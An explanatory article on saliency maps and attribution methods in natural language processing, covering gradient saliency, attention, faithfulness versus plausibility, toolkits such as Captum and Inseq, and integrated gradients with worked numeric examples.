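# Saliency maps in natural language processing and their simpler substitutes

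## How a model scores a text, and what a saliency map shows

A saliency map displays a score for how important each part of an input is to one output of a model. For a text, the parts are words or pieces of words, and the map is usually the text itself, with stronger colour behind the words that score higher. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language, use these maps to investigate why a system labelled a film review negative or produced one word rather than another. The systems are neural networks, which compute their outputs in too many small arithmetic steps for anyone to follow by eye. A procedure that produces the scores is called an attribution method. There are many, and they often disagree about the same sentence. Partly for that reason, some researchers use simpler displays instead, such as plots of a network's internal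 numbers or a record of how the output changes when they delete a word.

### From words to a score

A model that labels reviews as positive or negative might be given the review "The plot drags and the acting is awful". Software first cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model works with. Common English words are mostly single tokens, so this review comes to about eight. Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

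The model then represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Jurafsky and Martin print one with fifty numbers, beginning 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095, but large models use thousands. A single number seldom stands for anything a person could name. The whole list works like a position on a map, where tokens with related meanings lie close together. For example, "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "soup".

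The embeddings pass through the network's layers. Each layer consists of small computing units that each multiply a list of numbers by their own weights and output one number for the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. The last layer produces one score for each class. Suppose the review gets 3.1 for "negative" and −0.4 for "positive". A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which here gives 97% and 3%.

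A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Such a model can also classify texts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) gave film reviews to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in a prompt that offered "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and compared only the scores of those two tokens. Whatever the model, an attribution method starts from one number in the output and works out how much each input token contributed to it.

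### Gradients

Many attribution methods rely on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. If raising the third number in the embedding of "awful" by 0.01 raises the negative score by 0.02, the gradient for that number is 2. If the score doesn't change, the gradient is 0. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and computes the gradients for all the input numbers in a single pass, so nobody has to test each number separately. Engineers also use it in training to find which way to adjust the weights.

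A gradient describes the model only near the actual input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the score for a class, close to a given input, as *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the input, *w* is the list of gradients and *b* is a constant. If the model were exactly a weighted sum of this kind, the same *w* would apply to every input. In a deep network, the gradients can change sharply a short distance away.

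### How a model combines words

The meaning of "awful" depends on whether it follows "is" or "is not", so a model must combine information from different tokens. A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and keeps a list of numbers called its state. At each token, it computes a new state from the old one and the token's embedding. It scores only the final state, so information from the first words must be preserved through every later update. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates, small units that control how much of the old state stays and how much new information enters. A bidirectional LSTM also processes the text from end to start. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained all three on sentences from film reviews. The plain recurrent network correctly classified 85.0% of sentences as positive or negative,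 the LSTM 87.0% and the bidirectional LSTM 87.8%.

Attention is another way to combine tokens. It computes a raw score for each token's current list of numbers, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and adds the lists together in those proportions. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give the usual formula, which is the softmax again. The weight of token *i* is exp(*e*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*e*ₖ) over all the tokens, where *e* is the raw score. Three tokens with raw scores of 0, 0 and 1 get weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The LSTM classifiers that researchers often study have one such mechanism on top of the recurrent states, so each token has one weight.

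Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention in every layer. Before them, recurrent networks and LSTMs dominated sequence modelling (Ontario Tech University, *Foundations of Transformer-Based Language Modeling*, 2026). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer processes text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for every position in the text. The layer adds the heads' output to the token's list of numbers, passes the result through a small network, and adds that output too. In GPT-type models, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, and the model scores the next token from the list at the last position. BERT, a Google transformer that features in much of the research on saliency, uses the text on both sides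 of a word. A transformer therefore has a separate attention weight for "awful" in every head of every layer, for every position that can draw on the word.

### The map, and why words are harder than pixels

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient saliency map for images. They computed the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel and drew pixels with larger absolute gradients brighter. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one "where a small change would most change the prediction". *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) interprets maps of film reviews the same way, as showing the words that need to change least to move the score most.

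In an invented map of the negative score for the review above, "awful" is deep red and "drags" is a paler red. "Acting" and "plot" have a faint tint, and "the", "and" and "is" are almost white. A reader would conclude that the model responded to the two words of complaint. Each map covers only one output, so a map of the positive score could look different. A language model that writes a fifty-token reply makes fifty predictions, and each could have its own map.

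A saliency map for text usually combines each word's gradients into one score before colouring the word, a step that images hardly need. A grey pixel is one number and has one gradient. A colour pixel has three, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. A word has as many gradients as its embedding has numbers. Li and colleagues drew them all, so their map of "I hate the movie" has a row for each word and sixty columns. Most later maps reduce each row to one score. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, remarks that pixels mean little on their own. A word means a great deal to the reader, but the numbers in its embedding do not, so intuition doesn't help in deciding how to combine their gradients.

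The choice can reverse a map. In this invented case, two words have embeddings of only two numbers each.

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Length of the gradient | Average of the gradient | Dot product of gradient and embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | (3, −4) | (2, 1) | 5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| acting | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 1.4 | 1 | 4 |

With the same model and the same gradients, the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of squares) makes "awful" more than three times as important as "acting", while the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, makes "awful" half as important as "acting". The average gives "awful" a negative score because its two large gradients partly cancel. A length is never negative, so a map that uses it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the score.

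Saliency maps of real models can also disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show several maps of one film-review sentence for a BERT classifier. The token "eastwood" has the highest score when they use the length of the gradient and the lowest when they use the dot product. A developer checking whether the classifier ties actors' names to verdicts could find support for either answer. When a name or a long word spans several tokens, someone must also decide how to combine their scores. Eshuijs and colleagues tried the sum and the maximum, and neither was consistently better.

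### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map that puts its deepest colour on "awful" looks sensible but may not be correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did.

The film-review experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues shows how a saliency map could be plausible without being faithful. The team planted actors' names in 0.3% of the training reviews, so that one actor appeared only in negative reviews and another only in positive ones. The trained model classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original names in place. When the team substituted the name of the actor from the negative reviews, the figure fell to 54%, although the reviewers' opinions were unchanged.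 If the model labelled a warm review negative because of that name, but the map highlighted "slow" in a remark about the film's opening, a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had made too much of a small complaint. A faithful map would highlight the actor's name, which would look like a malfunction.

Such faults also arise without anyone planting them. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) examines small edits that reverse the prediction of a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews. The edits replaced numerical ratings far more often than would be expected from how frequently ratings appear. To make a review positive, they removed low ratings such as "4/10" and inserted high ones. The paper concludes that when a review contains a rating, the classifier may ignore everything else in it.

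Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that showing that users make better decisions with the maps does not establish faithfulness. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking maps and would make good decisions, yet no map would contain any information about how the system reached its answer. For a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Bastings and Filippova argue that developers also need faithfulness first, because they want to find where the model departs from human intuition.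 Complete faithfulness is probably impossible because any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer that researchers measure degrees of it.

### Two synonyms

It would be easier to measure faithfulness if the right scores were at least clear for a model that one understands completely. They are not always clear, even for a tiny one. Let *x*₁ be 1 if a review contains the word "awful" and 0 if it does not, and let *x*₂ do the same for "terrible". The model's negative score is

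score = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂),

that is, the sum of the two inputs, capped at 1. A review with neither word scores 0. A review with either word scores 1, and so does a review with both.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to expose a weakness in several attribution methods. The paper calls the behaviour saturation, meaning that the inputs have already pushed the output as far as it will go. Real classifiers can do much the same, since the probability that a review is negative cannot rise above 1 however many insults the review contains.

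In "The acting is awful", which scores 1, "awful" should get the whole point. "An awful film with terrible acting" also scores 1, but it is less clear how many points "awful" and "terrible" should each get. Half a point each would add up to the score, though either word alone would have been enough to produce it. A full point each would reflect that, but the total would be two points for a score of one. Zero for both could also be defended, because removing just one of the words would leave the score unchanged.

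## How saliency maps spread through language research

By June 2014, six months after Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps for images, other researchers were computing them for text. By 2019 the maps appeared in most papers that tried to explain a language system's answers, and anyone using free software could draw one with a few lines of code.

### From photographs to film reviews

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in photographs, although they had trained their network only to name the objects. They assumed that the brightest pixels of a map belonged to the object, used a colour-segmentation program to extend that region to similar pixels, and drew a box around the result. In the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet image-recognition challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning system, which was trained on marked positions, had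 an error rate of 29.9%. The team's own entry from the year before, also trained on marked positions, had an error rate of 50.0%, so the maps evidently contained information about where the object was.

The calculation also suited text because backpropagation works through many kinds of layer. The deconvolutional network, an earlier way of visualising image networks, was designed for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of the input. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) pointed out this advantage of backpropagation in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, where they applied the technique to film reviews.

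Their network first combined the embeddings of the words in each sentence into one embedding for the sentence. It then combined the sentence embeddings into one for the whole review, which it used to label the review positive or negative. Since each sentence had its own embedding, it could also have its own score.

To compute the scores, Denil and colleagues first used the network to label the review. They then computed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, as if the opposite label were correct, which made the loss as large as possible. Backpropagation gave the gradient of the loss with respect to each number in a sentence's embedding, and the dot product of the gradients and the embedding gave the sentence's score. The same dot product put "acting" above "awful" in the invented two-word example. The team ranked sentences by the size of the score and ignored its sign,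 so a sentence could rank high even if it had pushed the network away from the label it had given.

The highest-ranked sentences then served as a summary of the review. Many reviewers begin by describing the plot or saying where they saw the film, and the summaries consistently left such sentences out.

Nobody had marked the right sentences in the 25,000 test reviews, so the team needed another way to judge the summaries. They trained a separate, simple classifier on full reviews. It used naive Bayes, a method that here treated a text as a collection of words in no particular order. They then counted how often it still gave the right label when it received only the extracted sentences. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, a second paper that followed in December, report these results:

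| Text given to the classifier | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Full review | 83.04% |
| Two top-scoring sentences, two-stage network | 81.71% |
| Two top-scoring sentences, simpler network | 80.39% |
| Two random sentences | 74.48% |
| First and last sentence | 68.62% |

Cutting a review to the two sentences that scored highest under the two-stage network lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while cutting it to two random sentences lowered it by 8.6. The team also used the gradient technique to score sentences with a simpler network that added up the embeddings of all the words. Sentences chosen this way beat random selection by 5.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the two-stage network, so most of the benefit did not depend on the more elaborate design.

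The test measures whether the extracts contain the reviewer's opinion. A sentence full of praise would help the naive Bayes classifier whether or not the original network had relied on it. The results are therefore good evidence that the summaries capture the opinion, but they do not establish that the scores reflect what the network relied on.

### Why researchers took them up

Scores for single words became common over the next two years. In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) name attention and the gradient as two widely used ways to compute them. For attention they cite a 2015 translation system by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, and for the gradient they cite Li and colleagues' experiments of the same year. In 2016 Aubakirova and Bansal used gradient maps on a network that recognised politeness. That year Ribeiro,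 Singh and Guestrin published LIME, which scores words by fitting a simple model to a system's answers on altered copies of a text.

By October 2018 the subject had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, at one of the main NLP conferences. It received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. The organisers' report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), describes saliency and attention maps as a well-represented approach. Some contributors displayed word importance in other ways. Gupta and Schütze, for example, plotted a network's running score from the first word of a sentence to the last, so that a sudden jump marked an important word.

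Gradient maps appealed to researchers partly because they were easy to make. A map takes one backward pass, and Danilevsky and colleagues note that most deep-learning software can compute the gradients with a single command. Simonyan and colleagues had stressed that the maps needed no annotation beyond the labels used in training. Denil and colleagues added that their network could classify, visualise and summarise after being trained only once, as a classifier. A researcher with a working model could thus have a map within minutes, without changing the model or collecting new data.

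Danilevsky and colleagues suggest that saliency displays are popular because many kinds of user can easily understand them, though they did not test this. Text makes the displays easier to understand because the highlighted parts are words the reader already knows. At BlackboxNLP, Krug and Stober tried similar techniques on a speech recogniser, whose input was a spectrogram, a plot of sound frequencies over time. They concluded that the maps of single predictions rarely showed an interpretable pattern. A spectrogram is hard even for specialists to read, and colouring parts of it does not help much.

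Because the maps were easy to read, researchers were tempted to judge them by eye. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed, 32 had no standard evaluation of their explanations or only an informal one, which typically meant discussing whether a few examples matched human intuition. Twelve papers compared explanations with known answers, nine used between one and 25 human judges, and some did both. Agreement with intuition is a sign of plausibility, so most of these papers gave little evidence of faithfulness.

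### The toolkits

Until 2019, anyone who wanted a saliency map of a new language model usually had to adapt someone else's code. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) wrote in *AllenNLP Interpret* that most existing programs were for computer vision, or for one model or task, and that model developers rarely used explanations as a result. Their toolkit worked with any model built in AllenNLP, a software library for language research. It offered three gradient methods and two ways of altering the input, and displayed the results in a web browser. Demonstrations covered six tasks, including answering questions about a passage and finding names in a text. Users could substitute a different model for any of these tasks by changing one line of code.

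In one demonstration, BERT predicted the missing word in a sentence about someone who "rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%. The saliency map highlighted "emergency" and "her", which suggested that the pronoun's gender had influenced the choice of profession. A user would have to change "her" to "his" and run the model again to confirm this.

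Captum, a library from Facebook, extended the same convenience to any model written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes how the library handles text, images, audio and video, and lets users switch between attribution methods with little extra work. The library also divides slow calculations among several processors. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, took 42 seconds for one image on one graphics processor and 15 seconds on eight. The calculation used 2,990 steps along the path, while a plain gradient map uses one.

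Captum also included two measures of a map's quality. Maximum sensitivity is the largest relative change in the scores when the input changes slightly. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)².

Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either word alone is enough for a score of 1. A tester removes "awful", "terrible" or both, equally often. The predicted change in the review's score is the sum of the removed words' saliency scores. The actual change is 0 when one word is removed and 1 when both are.

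| Points for each word | Squared error, one word removed | Squared error, both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three maps, the one that gives each word half a point has the lowest infidelity. But if the tester only removed one word at a time, a map that gives each word zero points would have a perfect infidelity of 0. We therefore have to decide which changes to the input matter before we can use infidelity to judge which map is right. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report an infidelity of 0.00 for each of six short film reviews. They altered the inputs by tiny random amounts, which hardly change the output, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing a whole word.

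*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google tool, later renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool, that shows saliency maps, attention weights, plots of embeddings and accuracy figures together on a browser page. Users can also edit a text and see the new prediction at once. In the paper's example, a BERT classifier correctly labels "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and the maps highlight "not" and "ultimate", suggesting which words to test. Removing "not" makes the prediction strongly positive, while replacing "ultimate" with "worst" makes it mildly positive.

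These tools mainly served classifiers. When a system writes text, each prediction depends partly on the tokens it has already produced. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) built the *Inseq* library for this case. It produces a grid that scores the effect of every earlier token on every new one, and a basic analysis takes three lines of code. They contrast it with Alammar's Ecco library (2021), which specialises in interactive pictures of a model's internal workings. Ecco suits the close study of a few examples, while Inseq is better suited to repeated measurements over whole datasets.

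Sarti and colleagues used Inseq to examine an error in which a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with *zijn* ("his") instead of "her". In the saliency map's column for *zijn*, the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while *leraar* ("male teacher"), which the model had already generated, scored 0.13. The model probably used *zijn* to match *leraar*, a link that a map of the English sentence alone would not have shown.

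They also had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences of the form "He/she is a …", each with a different occupation. Turkish uses one pronoun for both sexes, and the model chose "she" only five times. With plain gradients, the occupation word tended to score higher the further the occupation's US workforce was from an even split between men and women, though the correlation was modest (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). With integrated gradients, the correlation was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. A researcher who had tried only integrated gradients might have concluded that gender stereotypes had no bearing on how much the occupation mattered.

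### How common the maps are

Two surveys give figures for how many researchers use these methods, but neither counts gradient maps separately. Danilevsky and colleagues searched the main NLP conferences from 2013 to 2019 for titles with words such as "explainability" and "interpretability". They found 107 papers and kept the 50 that tried to show how a model reaches its results. Of these, 29 explained predictions by the importance of input features, such as words. The survey's summary table lists 33 papers with saliency displays, which are these 29 and four that fitted a simpler substitute model, as LIME does. The largest group, with 22 papers, mixes attention weights with gradients and other methods. The search would have missed papers that printed a heat map without mentioning explanation in the title. Saliency was therefore the usual display in research on explanation, but the figures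 don't measure how often it appeared in NLP as a whole.

The second survey, Calderon and Reichart's *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), is much larger. It retrieved 14,676 papers and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to screen their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,009 of them as relevant and sorted these by type of explanation. One author checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model on the type in 92% of cases, so small differences between categories may not be reliable.

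Within NLP, the share of papers using feature attribution fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024. Calderon and Reichart count attention weights as feature attribution. The share using natural-language explanations, in which a system justifies its own answer in words, rose from about 10% to about 25%. The number of papers on interpretability roughly doubled after large language models (LLMs) arrived, so a smaller share does not mean that fewer people draw saliency maps.

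The figures for 2023 and 2024 link the shift to LLMs:

| Type of explanation | NLP, no LLM | NLP, with LLM | Other fields, no LLM | Other fields, with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 37.4% | 19.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| SHAP or LIME | 6.3% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| Natural-language explanation | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |

Attribution was about half as common in NLP papers that used an LLM as in those that did not. Calderon and Reichart point out that anyone can ask a chatbot to explain itself, while many older methods were designed to explain a single decision and do not easily extend to a whole generated text. They also argue that a score for every token of a long text can overwhelm the reader. The popularity of chatbots' own explanations worries them, because other studies have found such explanations unfaithful.

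SHAP and LIME, two methods that work with almost any kind of data, are more popular outside NLP, where they account for 9.6% of the papers over the whole decade, against 4.3% within NLP. Calderon and Reichart attribute the difference to well-documented software that researchers in other fields already know. This fits the complaint in *AllenNLP Interpret* that awkward code held back adoption, but Calderon and Reichart did not ask researchers why they chose a method. The remaining attribution methods are still the largest category both outside NLP, at 39.0%, and within it, at 32.8%.

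Needs also differ between fields. A doctor or patient usually wants to know about one case, and about two-thirds of the healthcare papers explain single predictions, as a saliency map does. Neuroscience researchers often compare a model's internal numbers with brain activity, and only a quarter of the papers in that field explain single predictions.

### Current uses

Developers still use saliency tools to find errors and biases. Sarti and colleagues also cite work that uses attribution scores to detect when a translation system has invented content. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent library with ten attribution methods for both classifiers and text generators. By default, the library scores whole words because pieces of words can be hard to interpret. Most of its maps take seconds to compute. Poché and colleagues report one industrial application, a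 2026 case study on NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots of hazards and closures.

They recommend comparing several methods, since similar scores from different methods can mean different things, and confirming any finding with a further test, such as editing the text. They also offer explanations based on concepts, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal numbers that a person or another model labels.

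*Interpreto* uses an imagined case to show why a developer might need both saliency maps and concept-based explanations. A classifier often names the wrong emotion, although the words highlighted in its saliency maps look sensible. The concepts suggest that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well. The developer checks further and finds that some labels are wrong because the data came from sources that numbered the emotions differently. A saliency map could hardly have shown this, because the model may well have responded to the right words and attached the wrong label to them.

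## Gradient methods: what they compute and where they fail

A plain gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in a word's embedding, but most people who look at a saliency map want to know how much the word contributed to the output. Researchers have devised several ways to estimate this contribution from gradients, and each fails on some simple cases.

### Sensitivity and contribution

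The simplest score is the gradient norm, which is the length of a word's list of gradients:

gradient norm of word *i* = ‖∇ᵢ*f*‖,

where *f* is the output and ∇ᵢ*f* is the list of its gradients with respect to the numbers in the word's embedding. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use the sum of the absolute gradients or the sum of their squares instead of the length. Both have the advantage that the scores of the pieces of a word add up to a score for the whole word.

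Gradient×input, which Denil and colleagues used to pick sentences from film reviews, takes the dot product of the gradients and the embedding **x**ᵢ:

gradient×input of word *i* = ∇ᵢ*f* · **x**ᵢ.

Gradient and gradient×input can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose the score is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2. The gradient is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so *a* ranks first: adding 0.01 to *a* would raise the score three times as much as adding 0.01 to *b*. Gradient×input gives 0.3 for *a* and 2 for *b*, which are their contributions to the total score of 2.3, so *b* ranks first.

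Bastings and Filippova call the first quantity sensitivity and the second saliency. Since people draw saliency maps of both, "contribution" is a clearer name for the second. Sensitivity is harder to interpret for text than for images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but changing a word replaces its embedding with a quite different one.

Gradient×input estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding were set to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out. The estimate is exact for a linear function such as 3*a* + *b*. For a nonlinear network it can be badly wrong, because it extrapolates from the slope at the actual input all the way to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs 0 until its input reaches 10, and the input minus 10 after that. At an input of 9.99, the output and the gradient×input score are both 0. At 10.01, the output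 is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 10.01. The score exceeds the output by 10 because it leaves out the unit's bias, a constant of −10 that a saliency map does not show.

### Three sentences about a movie

Li and colleagues encountered the limits of sensitivity in one of the first studies to draw gradient maps of single words. Like Simonyan and colleagues, they approximated the class score by a weighted sum, *w*·*e* + *b* (a first-order Taylor approximation), where *e* is the embeddings and *w* is the gradients. Their saliency score for each number in each embedding was |*w*|, the absolute value of its gradient, which they described as showing how much that number contributes to the decision. But |*w*| leaves out *e*, so it measures sensitivity, not contribution.

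They trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews in which every phrase has a sentiment label. The models had a positive-or-negative task and a second task with five grades from "very negative" to "very positive". On the five-grade task, the plain recurrent network classified 42.9% of sentences correctly, the LSTM 46.9% and the bidirectional LSTM 48.8%. They then drew saliency maps of three sentences that all contained "hate".

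For "I hate the movie", all three models had high scores for "hate". The bidirectional LSTM had the clearest focus, with scores close to zero for every other word. For "I hate the movie that I saw last night", all three models again gave the right label, and "hate" still stood out in this longer sentence. The plain network's map also had high scores for words unrelated to sentiment.

The third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain network's map, only the second clause stood out. A reader would conclude that the network had not retained the first clause and would expect a positive label. Yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative. Given only "though the plot is interesting", it predicted "positive" with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have decided the label, even though its words had the lower scores.

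Li and colleagues called this a limitation of saliency visualisation. They suggested that first derivatives only roughly approximate what each word contributes and may not be enough for highly nonlinear models. The LSTM's map of the same sentence emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's emphasised "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". A reader could not have told from the three maps alone that the plain network's was the misleading one. The team discovered this only by running the model on part of the sentence.

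The same doubt applies to their second experiment, in which a network learned to reproduce an English sentence. When it wrote "hate", the scores were high around "hate" in the input. Later in the sentence, the words it had just written scored higher and the input words lower. Li and colleagues concluded that the input's influence fades as the output grows. Their maps show that the network became less sensitive to the input, which does not necessarily mean that the input contributed less.

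### Saturation

In the model with the synonyms "awful" and "terrible", min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), a word can matter and still have a gradient of 0. When both words are present, the sum is 2 and the score is capped at 1. Changing *x*₁ slightly, say to 0.99, leaves the sum above 1, so the score stays the same. The gradient is therefore 0 for each word, and so are the gradient norm and gradient×input. The saliency map would be blank even though the model gives the review its most negative possible score.

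A feature that affects the output can have a gradient of zero if the output has saturated, meaning that it no longer changes as the feature increases. This can happen even with a single input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a one-input model whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although only that input could have produced the output. They argue that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score, a requirement that plain gradients fail.

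Flattening at the output affects the map differently from flattening inside the network. In a classifier with two classes, a probability close to 1 shrinks every word's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of the words can stay the same. Flattening inside the network may affect some words and not others. If a unit that responds strongly to "hate" is saturated and a unit that responds weakly to "interesting" is not, the less important word would have the larger gradient. This could explain the plain network's map of the third movie sentence, though Li and colleagues did not test for it.

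A popular refinement called SmoothGrad addresses a different problem. Gradients in deep networks can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, which makes maps look noisy. SmoothGrad adds small random amounts to the input *n* times and averages the gradients, in the form that *GrAInS* (2025) gives:

SmoothGrad of word *i* = (1/*n*) Σ ∇ᵢ*f*(**x** + noise).

In the two-synonym model, adding noise of around 0.1 to each input leaves the sum far above 1 in nearly every noisy copy, so the average gradient is still 0.

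### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to collect gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, before the model saturates. The path is a straight line, and the score for each input number is

IG*ᵢ* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the line from **x**′ to **x**,

where **x**′ is the baseline. To score a word, software adds up the results for all the numbers in its embedding. The exact average is an integral, which software approximates by computing the gradient at a limited number of points.

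For the two synonyms, take the baseline in which both inputs are 0. Five steps along the path look like this:

| Share of the path | *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Sum | Score | Gradient for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the exact average is 0.5. Each word's input changed by 1, so each word gets 0.5, and together they account for the full score of 1. Five steps give each word only 0.4, because the sampled points do not split evenly between the two halves. With 101 steps, each word gets 0.495.

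When the average is exact, the scores add up to *f*(**x**) − *f*(**x**′), a property called completeness. Users can therefore check the total to see whether an approximation is too coarse. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system built on LSTMs. Some later work uses far fewer. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used 16 to save memory, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, used eight.

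Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. In questions with numeric answers, the maps highlighted "how many", as expected, and also "total number", which suggested a new rule. In a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, "charles" counted towards predicting a yes-or-no answer, which looks like an accident of the training data.

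In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justified integrated gradients by its mathematical properties because they could not find an experiment that would separate the model's errors from the attribution method's. If a map highlights an odd word, the model may have used that word, or the method may be at fault. They presented a proof that the straight line from the baseline to the input is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four corrected sets of conditions that single the method out.

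Such proofs help only if one accepts their conditions. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero. Integrated gradients attributes the full score of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, and attributes 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

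### What counts as no word

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's output for a text and its output for a baseline, so different baselines can produce different maps that are each correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the model *x*₁ × *x*₂. It can be thought of as a detector for the phrase "not good", which outputs 1 only if both words are present. If the baseline contains neither word, each word gets ½. If the baseline already contains "not", "good" gets 1 and "not" gets 0.

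The choice of baseline also changes the result for the synonyms. If the baseline review already contains "terrible", adding "awful" leaves the score at 1, and both words get zero instead of half a point each. Both results are among the three defensible answers for this model.

A black picture is a natural baseline for images because it is a valid input with nothing in it, but text has no equally obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used a zero vector for every word and admitted that it "does not correspond to a valid input". They argued that it still works because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word's embedding approaches zero as its importance does. They also recommend checking that the model's score for the baseline is near zero. If a classifier gives a review a 97% probability of being negative and the row of zeros 40%, the words' scores add up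 to only the difference, 57 percentage points.

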